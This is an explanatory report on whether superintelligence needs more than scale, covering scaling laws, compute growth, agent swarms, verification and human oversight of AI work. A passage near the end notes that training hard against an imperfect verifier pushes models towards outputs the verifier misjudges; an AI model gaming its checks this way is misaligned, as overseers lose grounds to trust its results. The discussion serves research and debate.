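# Does superintelligence need more than scale? Coordination, verification and human oversight

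## What superintelligence means here, and what counts as scale

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people at nearly every kind of cognitive work. Nobody has built one, but some companies are openly trying. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, presents "Humanist Superintelligence" as the company's goal. Researchers disagree about what it would take. Much of the progress of the past decade came from scale, which means more of the same inputs: longer training runs, more chips and, lately, more copies of a model running at once. Some expect scale alone to be enough. Others think a large population of AI systems will also need ways to divide its work and check the results, and people to direct it. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, since "superintelligence", "scale" and "requires"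 each have more than one meaning.

This report uses the definition of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with later technology they might simply build an ASI and give it the problem. AlphaGo, which beats the best human players at the board game Go, is not an ASI because it is superhuman in only one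 domain.

This definition covers both a single very large model and a group of smaller ones. Genewein and colleagues write that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, so a large enough group of human-level systems would count if it worked well enough together. They considered but rejected a stricter test, under which a system becomes superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. The definition they kept leaves open whether humans could still improve a superintelligent system's performance.

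### What extra agents do for each form of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the subject differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects interacting. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

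Adding agents directly helps collective superintelligence if the task can be split into parts, but it does much less for speed. The notes to *Superintelligence 5* give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one person would. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, makes the same point about corporations, which can design every part of a smartphone but could never write an operating system in one minute, however many people they hired. On quality, the site suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although Einstein succeeded.

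The physics example is an intuition, and no one can run the experiment. A reader commenting on the article also questions the limit it implies. The reader distinguishes minds that merely run in parallel from minds whose work somebody has organised, and conjectures that clever enough organisation of human-level minds could match a faster or deeper one. The limit is also less strict in Bostrom's own scheme, where each form of superintelligence is good at different tasks but any of them could eventually build the others, so a group of agents that cannot think like Einstein might still develop a system that can.

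### Pathways and frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run at the same time and speed one another up:

- **Scaling:** more compute, larger models and more data. Only this route has a past record from which to extrapolate.
- **New paradigms:** architectures or training methods that depart sharply from today's, and that nobody can forecast well.
- **Collectives:** groups of AGI systems, either organised on purpose or formed through something like a market, that together do what no member could.
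- **Recursive improvement:** AI that speeds up the research behind the next AI.

They also list seven frictions, each with forces that might offset it.

| Friction | What would go wrong | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data runs short | Synthetic data, simulations, data from agents' own activity |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
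| Limits of neural networks | Large pretrained networks never reach AGI, even with additions | Further research, some of it with AI help |
| Harder research | Each advance costs more effort than the last | AI researchers that need fewer experiments |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Working in groups, learning from interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level fast enough | Automated test-writing, AI help for human reviewers |
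| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits | Commercial pressure and rivalry between states |

Genewein and colleagues say that how much each friction matters is an open research question. Their table of frictions has no separate row for coordination, but they address it when discussing collectives. They warn that larger groups need more orchestration and bureaucracy, which could quickly bring diminishing returns.

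### Four things called scale

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text so takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Large models take far more. Based on figures in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Microsoft AI puts the growth for frontier models at a trillionfold in fifteen years.

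Inference compute is what a finished model uses each time it answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) treats it as another axis of scale, alongside model size, data and training compute. "Reasoning" models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they do better when given more compute for it. A user can also have a model make many attempts and keep the best. Genewein and colleagues say these gains run out fairly soon in current models, and they doubt that this kind of scaling alone could take an AGI to superintelligence.

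Hardware means the chips and the memory and connections that supply them with data. Adding chips does not bring a proportional gain if they are left waiting for data from memory or from each other. Better algorithms have the same effect as extra chips, so researchers often speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

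The remaining kind of scale is the number of agents. A laboratory can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, so a workforce of artificial researchers could grow twentyfold within hours or weeks, whereas human researchers need years of training. Copying doesn't make any individual system more capable, and whether it makes the group more capable depends on what the copies do together.

A company can use the same chips for a larger model, longer reasoning or more copies of the model, but with a fixed budget it has to choose between them. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so doubling its size halves the number of copies that a given set of chips can run at the same speed. Someone who says that "scale" will be enough may mean any of the three.

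### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, so that they can predict the result of a larger one. The usual form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. C is compute (or model size, or data), A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows. L∞ is the loss that remains however large C gets, because text is partly unpredictable.

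*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of 0.091 for compute in one set of language models. Suppose a model's loss is 1.00 above the floor. With ten times the compute, the gap shrinks to 0.81, with a hundred times to 0.66, and with a thousand times to 0.53. Halving the gap takes about 2,000 times the compute.

For the original scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted formulas with no floor, although they noted that the curve must eventually flatten. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so by their formula halving the total loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The figure of 2,000 is for halving only the part of the loss above the floor, so the two figures are not estimates of the same quantity.

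Forethought calls this "poor but predictable scaling". The predictability is well supported. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says the law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so results from cheap small models could be used to forecast those of an expensive large one. Bu and colleagues forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% throughout its training, using runs of models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, though the 7-billion-parameter model is less than twice the size of the largest of these. A fit can still fail outside the range that produced it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

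"Poor" is more debatable, because it depends on the measure. Loss is logarithmic, so a fall from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability of the right token from about 0.25% to about 5%. That is a twentyfold gain for a million times the compute, though it looks modest when measured by loss. Buyers pay for useful work, and Forethought itself grants that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures.

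These formulas describe one model's predictions. They don't cover what fifty copies achieve together, and Genewein and colleagues list "multi-agent scaling laws" among the open problems. A common way to express the combined effect of several agents is to raise their number to a power, called the parallel exponent. An exponent of 1 means that nothing is lost by working in parallel.

### A team of agents writes a payroll program

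An agent is a model that acts in steps towards a goal and uses tools. An agent building a company's new payroll software, for example, reads the specification, writes some code, runs it, gets an error message and tries again. Fifty agents working on the program in parallel are a swarm.

Orchestration means dividing a job, passing information between agents and combining their work. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, describes a swarm in which planner agents split a goal into pieces and worker agents carry them out. The planners run on the most capable models, and the workers usually run on cheaper ones. Cursor has used this design to build a web browser and solve mathematics problems. In the payroll case, a planner might assign overtime to one worker and tax to another, and make sure that both round to the penny in the same way. Whatever the planner does, some steps have to wait for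 others, which is called a serial bottleneck. For example, nobody can test the complete program before its parts exist, and adding a fifty-first agent does not shorten that wait.

Verification means establishing whether the output is correct. An employee who earns £15 an hour and works 45 hours, five of them at time and a half, should receive £712.50, and an automatic test can check that the program gives this figure. But if the latest union agreement pays double time and the agent that wrote the test had the old agreement, a program that uses the old rate passes and the wages are wrong. Asking the other forty-nine agents may not help, because copies of one model with the same documents tend to make the same mistake.

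Human oversight covers the people who set the goal, review the work, or have the authority to approve and stop it. Here a payroll manager might improve the result by noticing the outdated agreement, and the finance director decides whether the program goes live. The director may not change the code, but the company will not use the program to pay anyone until the director approves it.

### Three senses of "requires"

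The claim that superintelligence requires more than scale can mean, first, that no system, however large, could be superintelligent without something else. Such a requirement in principle is hard to establish. Genewein and colleagues point to approximations of AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent, that keep improving as compute grows, so in theory compute alone would lead to superintelligence and beyond. Some critics have looked for a barrier in computational complexity, since solving many problems exactly takes explosively more computing power as the problems grow. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that useful answers rarely have to be exact. For example, finding the shortest route through a large set of cities is a standard hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the optimum.

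A requirement can also hold only for present methods, in which case it can lapse as soon as someone finds a better one. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search quickly becomes impractical, and that in practice, "unlike in theory", further progress probably needs new ideas as well as more compute. They make an exception if large groups of AGI systems turn out to be superhuman through numbers alone.

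Or the requirement may concern trust. A result can be right while nobody yet has good grounds to rely on it.

If the agents writing the payroll program had been given the current union agreement and had made no mistakes, an engineer might say that the swarm did not require a human reviewer, meaning that the agents wrote a correct program without one. An accountant might say that it did, meaning that the company could not responsibly pay 5,000 people with a program that no one had reviewed. They use "require" differently, but they agree that the review did not change the code and that the company should not have skipped it. They would have a real disagreement if the engineer expected such swarms to catch an outdated union agreement by themselves and the accountant did not, and a trial of the swarms could settle that.

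## The view that more compute is enough

People who expect superintelligence from scale alone accept that it will have to check its own work and cooperate with other systems. They expect a model to acquire these skills as it gets larger or trains for longer, much as earlier models acquired translation and arithmetic, so nobody would need to supply them separately. This is a claim about what present methods need to reach superintelligence, so evidence can count for or against it. Even if it is true, people might not have good grounds to trust the resulting system.

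### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known source of the argument. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. Massive search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off while computation kept getting cheaper.

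At the end of the essay, Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for simple theories of space, objects, multiple agents and symmetry to build into their systems. He says they should build in only the general methods, search and learning, and let the system discover the rest. Applied to a swarm, this advice would favour training agents together until they find their own division of labour, rather than assigning them fixed roles as planners and workers.

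None of Sutton's cases involves a team of agents, though, and the lesson is easy to overstate. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding compute to naive brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Programs improved because people found ways to search fewer positions, such as by training a network to estimate who is winning, and compute made those methods effective.

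A year after Sutton's essay, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of GPT-2 and similar in design. It was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could translate, do arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), thought the important point was that nobody had built in this ability to learn new tasks. Under Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis", once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern attributed to DeepMind a weaker version, in which compute is necessary but people must also invent the right algorithms one piece at a time.

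In the mechanism Gwern proposed, a small network with little data can predict well enough by memorising. But no network can memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough data the most efficient way to predict the answers is to learn to add. The same pressure should lead networks to learn social skills. One of Gwern's examples is a dinner scene in which a dozen people scheme for power as they talk, which a good enough predictor would have to follow.

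### Forecasts and statements from the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the hypothesis to make a dated forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding another threefold gain. He expected effective compute, which combines the two, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, roughly as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

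Aschenbrenner's third source of progress was "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4 could solve about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made of real software tasks, but 14–23% inside Devin, a program that let it work as an agent. He counted self-checking and coordination as forms of unhobbling. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions. Such a model could work for the equivalent of months, and he imagined that it "coordinates with others" and finishes large projects on its own. He put wide error bars on all of this, mainly because internet text was running out.

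His guess about self-checking was largely right. Three months later OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. These models plan and correct themselves as they work. The guess about coordination is harder to judge, because most published scores are for one model working alone.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still holds the view in nearly its original form. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017 and had seen little since to contradict it. In his view, clever techniques matter much less than seven things: raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, training time, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors related to numerical stability. He said that pre-training, the phase in which a model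 learns to predict text, was still producing gains, and that reinforcement learning now showed the same pattern on many kinds of tasks.

Amodei bases his expectation of general skills on the early GPT models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, and abilities began to generalise only when GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects the same to happen with reinforcement learning as laboratories move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If he is right, an agent would not need specific training in running a team of agents, just as GPT-2 did not need specific training in each kind of text.

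He was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about wars and corporate turmoil, and partly about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He already saw skills carry over to these tasks from verifiable ones, but he allowed that they might not do so completely.

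OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, similarly credits the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

Sutton himself is unconvinced by language models, according to Patel, who had interviewed him the year before. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and custom-built exercises to learn to use Excel, so the industry may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that models need far more text than people do. He suggested that pre-training does some of what evolution did for the human brain, and guessed that the puzzle would not matter.

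It is also unclear what "scaling" covers. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that the industry has been committed to scaling since GPT-3, but that what it scales has shifted from parameters to compute, then to data and its quality, and then to reinforcement learning and reasoning. If every method that works counts as scaling, no successful method can be evidence against the hypothesis. Amodei can fairly reply that reinforcement learning was on his list from the start. A stricter test would compare coordination methods that people design with those that agents learn, as models grow. If the designed methods kept their advantage, the strong hypothesis would be wrong about coordination.

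### What tenfold a year adds up to

How far scale could go depends on how fast its inputs grow. Over the past decade, Genewein and colleagues estimate, better hardware has given about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms have needed about a third as much compute each year for the same performance. These gains multiply:

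1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10. Aschenbrenner's two increases of half an order of magnitude also multiply to 10, and a similar calculation in Forethought's essay on scaling gives 12. But all three rely heavily on data from the research group Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over a decade. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention a newer estimate of sixfold yearly improvement for algorithms. Using it instead of threefold multiplies the ten-year total by about a thousand.

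| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded estimate | 10× | 100,000× | 10 billion× |
| Algorithms improve 6× a year | 22.5× | 5.8 million× | 33 trillion× |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5× | 1,800× | 3.4 million× |

If the rounded trend held for ten years, every copy of an AI system that can run today could be replaced by more copies than there are people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues also work out a cautious case in which spending stops growing and the cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year. Even if models never got any better, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today, which only the richest laboratories can afford, would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

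The assumption about spending is the least likely to keep holding. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, it increases about 9,500 times in a decade. The largest technology companies already commit hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to Fortune (2026). Even starting from $100 billion, annual spending would reach nearly $10 trillion after five years, which is enormous but conceivable, and about $950 trillion after ten, roughly eight times what the world economy now produces in a year. Amodei is confident in scaling but more cautious with his own company's money. Fortune reports that he explained that even a slight miscalculation about spending could ruin Anthropic.

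Ten billion times the effective compute would not necessarily make a system ten billion times as capable. Genewein and colleagues think that capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, and so exponentially, or only by a constant amount for each tenfold increase, or somewhere in between. They find it hard to believe that billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short of superintelligence, and they suggest that the main question may be whether scaling can continue for long enough. But they treat the organisation of such a population as a separate problem. The arithmetic shows only how many systems there could be, so anyone who thinks compute is enough must also assume that the systems will learn to organise themselves.

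### The record so far

Progress on broad measures of AI ability has been fast and steady. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when the reasoning model o1-mini scored about 137. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 161, according to the news site ProPakistani. That is almost exactly the score expected if the record had kept rising at the same rate since o1-mini.

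Models without long reasoning improved by just 6 points a year, so more than half of the faster pace came with the reasoning models. Whether this counts in favour of scale depends on whether reinforcement learning and longer thinking count as more scaling or as a new idea. The index also cannot show whether capability grows linearly or exponentially. It rose in a nearly straight line while effective compute multiplied, but its points have no natural unit, and ten points near the top may be worth far more to a user than ten points lower down.

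ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

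The two scores differ because of the harness, or scaffolding, which is the software around a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness sets which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both versions. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it has written, like a person solving a puzzle from a notebook who keeps forgetting the reasoning behind the notes. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

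The adapted harness also cost less for GPT-6 Astra, at $19,000 against $26,000. On 96% of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median person tested. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had changed the same two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness.

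Someone who believes in scale can fairly call this unhobbling. The adapted harness lets the model keep its own reasoning, and it costs less. It contains no hints about the puzzles, no second agent and no outside checker. Better models also score higher without it. The leading models in March scored under 1%, and six months later GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with only the standard harness.

But people fixed GPT-6 Astra's memory problem by changing how the software handled the model's reasoning, not by adding compute, and the change raised its score by 37 percentage points. A swarm has many more such settings, including which agents see each other's notes and how long they keep them, so getting the settings wrong could have an even larger effect. If later models learn to write notes good enough to close the gap, that would be evidence that scale can replace at least this kind of scaffolding.

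### The scaling paradox

A steady gain for each multiplication of inputs is also what critics object to. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on the subject, calls it the scaling paradox: progress looks impressive over time and poor for the resources spent. His main example is Kaplan and colleagues' result that halving a language model's loss takes about a million times as much compute. Their exponent can be recovered from that one number:

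(10^6)^(−α) = 1/2, so α = log₁₀(2) / 6 ≈ 0.301 / 6 ≈ 0.05

The compute required therefore grows as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy is defined as 1/L. Even cutting the loss by a tenth takes about eight times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that a second halving would take another factor of a million, and that by a third it is probably "game over". He argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at every point on the curve by the same factor, so they do not change the exponent.

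Ord is still more pessimistic about reinforcement learning in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first full reasoning model. Giving the model 100 times as much compute when answering raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much training (100 × 100). OpenAI's chart for the later model o3 fits this estimate, with a rise from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

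Ord then compared this with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Earlier studies suggest that getting the same benefit from longer answers takes about 1,000 times the compute. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, or a million times the compute. The first gains added little to total compute because companies began with so little reinforcement learning. When it uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning before further gains required large increases in total compute.

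Amodei and Ord agree that scores rise by a constant amount each time training is multiplied by the same factor, though Amodei counts this as a success. Ord's exact ratio is less certain, because the training curves behind it come from one company and one mathematics contest. The continued rise of the Epoch index in 2026 doesn't refute him, because he expected some further progress and his complaint is about cost, which a capability index doesn't measure. But Amodei's and OpenAI's accounts of where their gains came from do count against Ord's remark that pre-training had stalled.

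### Replies to Ord

The simplest reply is that the inputs are growing exponentially. At tenfold a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years. With an exponent of 0.05, each year would cut the loss by about 11%, and a decade would cut it by 68%. If spending stopped growing, the decade would still cut it by a little over half. This calculation assumes no floor on the loss and extends the formula far past any data, so it shows only that a millionfold increase in compute is less daunting than it sounds. Ord accepts much of this. He thinks the people who bet on scaling saw that compute had a great deal of room to grow and that the prize might justify the cost. He adds that the models might become good enough to improve themselves before the money runs out. But the reply depends on the growth rates in the table above, and spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for much longer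 than the next few years.

Costs also fall quickly once a capability exists. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this point against Ord and adds that there is little data on reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues cite figures showing that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. If prices fall tenfold a year, an answer that needs 100 times the usual compute will cost as much in two years as an ordinary answer costs now. That helps people who can wait, but a laboratory that wants the next improvement must pay for another 100-fold increase in compute immediately.

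The more interesting reply is that a small fall in error can produce a large gain in ability. Gwern measures error in bits per character, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the next character. A model that guesses at random scores 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning words lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7. Most of the improvement comes from spelling and vocabulary, and the abilities people would call intelligence come with the last small reduction in error.

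Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream." Readers notice the mistake at once, but it is only one letter. A model that understood pronouns perfectly would have a loss less than 0.02 bits lower than one that guessed "he" or "she" at random. Confusing the living with the dead, or failing to follow an argument, adds even less to the loss. So a model could learn to keep track of who knows what in a group of people, which is much of what coordination requires, with a barely visible drop in loss.

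This makes the curve that Ord criticises a poor guide to usefulness, for his opponents as well as for him. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, when GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what a further fall in loss would bring. A laboratory can forecast the loss of its next model quite accurately without knowing whether that model will be able to run a team.

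## The view that more agents and chips give shrinking returns

The sceptics in this section accept that companies will keep adding chips and agents, but they doubt that each addition will help as much as the last. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that extra copies of a model mainly save time. Liang Ding and Xintong Wang, researchers at Alibaba, think compute is of limited use without information that has been checked against the world. The writer Tom Reed expects AI researchers shut inside a data centre to get better at tests and at little else. Their claims are about what present methods, or close relatives of them, can achieve, and none of them argues that superintelligence is impossible.

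### A million copies of one model

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, replies to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. Many such forecasts include millions of artificial researchers working side by side. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Forecasts of an explosion assume that parallel agents add a great deal to what AI can solve.
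2. In experiments, extra agents get through many problems sooner, but they do much less for the difficulty of the problems solved. Those gains shrink very quickly and may stop.
3. A breakthrough in how agents divide up hard problems would change this, but the structure of machine-learning problems may not allow one.
4. So even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

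Naam illustrates the gap between forecasts and experiments with two charts, one for 100 agents and one that he extrapolates to a billion. On the larger chart he sets each curve's gain from one agent to ten equal to one unit, which means that it compares the shapes of the curves and not the size of that first gain. The same rule applied to three simple curves, which are illustrations and not Naam's data, gives these figures:

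| How the benefit grows | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents (parallel exponent of 1) | 11 units | 111 million units |
| With its square root (parallel exponent of 0.5) | 4.2 units | 14,600 units |
| By a constant amount for each tenfold increase | 2 units | 9 units |

The top curve is between five and six times as high as the bottom one at 100 agents and about twelve million times as high at a billion, so nearly all of the gap at a billion comes from extending the curves past 100 agents.

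It also matters what the curves measure. Suppose one agent gains 10 points on a test whenever it thinks for ten times as long, and a swarm of N agents scores as well as one agent thinking √N times as long. Ten times as many agents then add 5 points. This swarm follows the bottom row of the table if we measure points, and the middle row if we measure the amount of thinking it replaces. Forecasters of an explosion usually care about the amount of research done, so charting their assumption against raw test scores would exaggerate the disagreement.

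Naam says he would like more experimental data, and he leaves open whether groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs. He lists measures to track and makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment that could change his mind.

### When speed amounts to solving harder problems

A swarm can be faster than one agent without being able to do anything new. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates tasks as networks of steps, where an agent can start a step only when the steps before it are finished. To separate speed from new ability, Chai scores each run on its coverage, which is the share of steps finished, and on the best result among those steps. A swarm that finishes hundreds of easy steps can have high coverage even if its best result is no better than a single agent's.

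Ord, the critic of scaling laws, regards swarms as a new form of inference scaling, according to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 475* (2026). In Ord's example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens.

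On these figures, someone with no deadline should let one agent think for longer. But most people have a deadline, so speed affects which problems get solved. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the compute an agent can spend on a task strongly affects what it can do. It also found that tasks which take skilled people longer need more compute, so a fixed compute budget rules out the longest and hardest tasks first. A time limit would do the same to an agent working alone, and a swarm could finish some of those tasks in time.

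If each tenfold increase in agents made the work four times as fast, which is within Ord's range, a problem that would take one agent 300 years would take 10,000 agents about 14 months. Nobody can wait 300 years, so for practical purposes the 10,000 agents can solve a problem that the single agent could not, and Naam's distinction between speed and intelligence doesn't matter much here.

It matters more if the work is hard to divide. If 5% of those 300 years is spent on steps that must be done in sequence, the swarm still needs at least 15 years, however many agents it has. The example also assumes that one agent would eventually finish, but another three centuries would not help an agent that starts repeating the same steps after a week.

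Many separate attempts may then work better than longer ones. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with 100 attempts and 63% with 10,000. Here too, greater numbers alone make harder problems solvable. But copies of one model share blind spots, so their attempts are not really independent, and something has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones. If the model cannot produce the idea at all, the chance stays at zero.

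The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, mentions a possible counterexample in his introduction. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. How strongly this counts against Naam's view depends on what one copy of the same model would have done with the same number of tokens.

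Ord draws almost the opposite conclusion from shrinking returns. He had hoped they would shrink faster. In Clark's summary, a threefold to fivefold benefit from ten times the agents is large enough that swarms of agents could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

### Compute without checked information

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, start from the frictions that Genewein and colleagues describe and argue that several of them have one cause. Whether the trouble is a shortage of training data, concepts borrowed from people, slow physical experiments or agents that cannot trust each other, what AI systems lack is "grounding". By this they mean a supply of verified facts about the world, such as that a payment cleared, a shipment arrived or a part met its specification. Their argument has two premises:

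1. Systems need an independent check on their outputs to keep improving. Models can generate text for themselves without limit, but a model trained only on such text gradually loses variety and contact with reality.
2. More compute makes better use of these checks but does not supply any.

They conclude that if the data and the verifiers stay the same, adding compute eventually hits a ceiling, which depends on how much verifiable information about the world the data and verifiers contain. They say only that the recent record is "consistent with" such a ceiling.

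Ding and Wang also give an inequality for what happens when a company trains a model against an imperfect verifier. Let ε measure how far the verifier's picture of outcomes is from the true one (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions), and let C be the largest possible size of the reward. Then

true reward ≥ measured reward − C√(2ε)

If C is 1 and ε is 0.02, the gap between measured and true reward can be as large as 0.2, so a system with an average measured reward of 0.95 could have a true reward as low as 0.75. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the possible gap to 0.02. More training against the same verifier does not change it. Ding and Wang infer that, beyond some point, a better verifier helps more than another tenfold increase in training.

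The inequality is weaker than the claim about a ceiling because it only limits how far the true reward can fall below the measured one, and the true reward may still rise as training continues. It also takes ε as given, but training hard against a verifier tends to push a model towards outputs that the verifier misjudges, which would make ε larger.

A second calculation applies to agents that use websites and other services designed for people. Such services shuffle search results, show outdated stock levels and respond at unpredictable speeds. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability δ, a task of k steps succeeds with probability δ^k. An agent buying parts might have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and confirm delivery. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds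 26% of the time.

Retries help more than these figures suggest. Allowing two attempts at each step raises the 53% success rate to 94%, provided the agent can tell when the first attempt has failed. Ding and Wang reply that time, cost and limits on requests restrict retries, and that long enough tasks fail anyway. A 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time if each step works 99% of the time.

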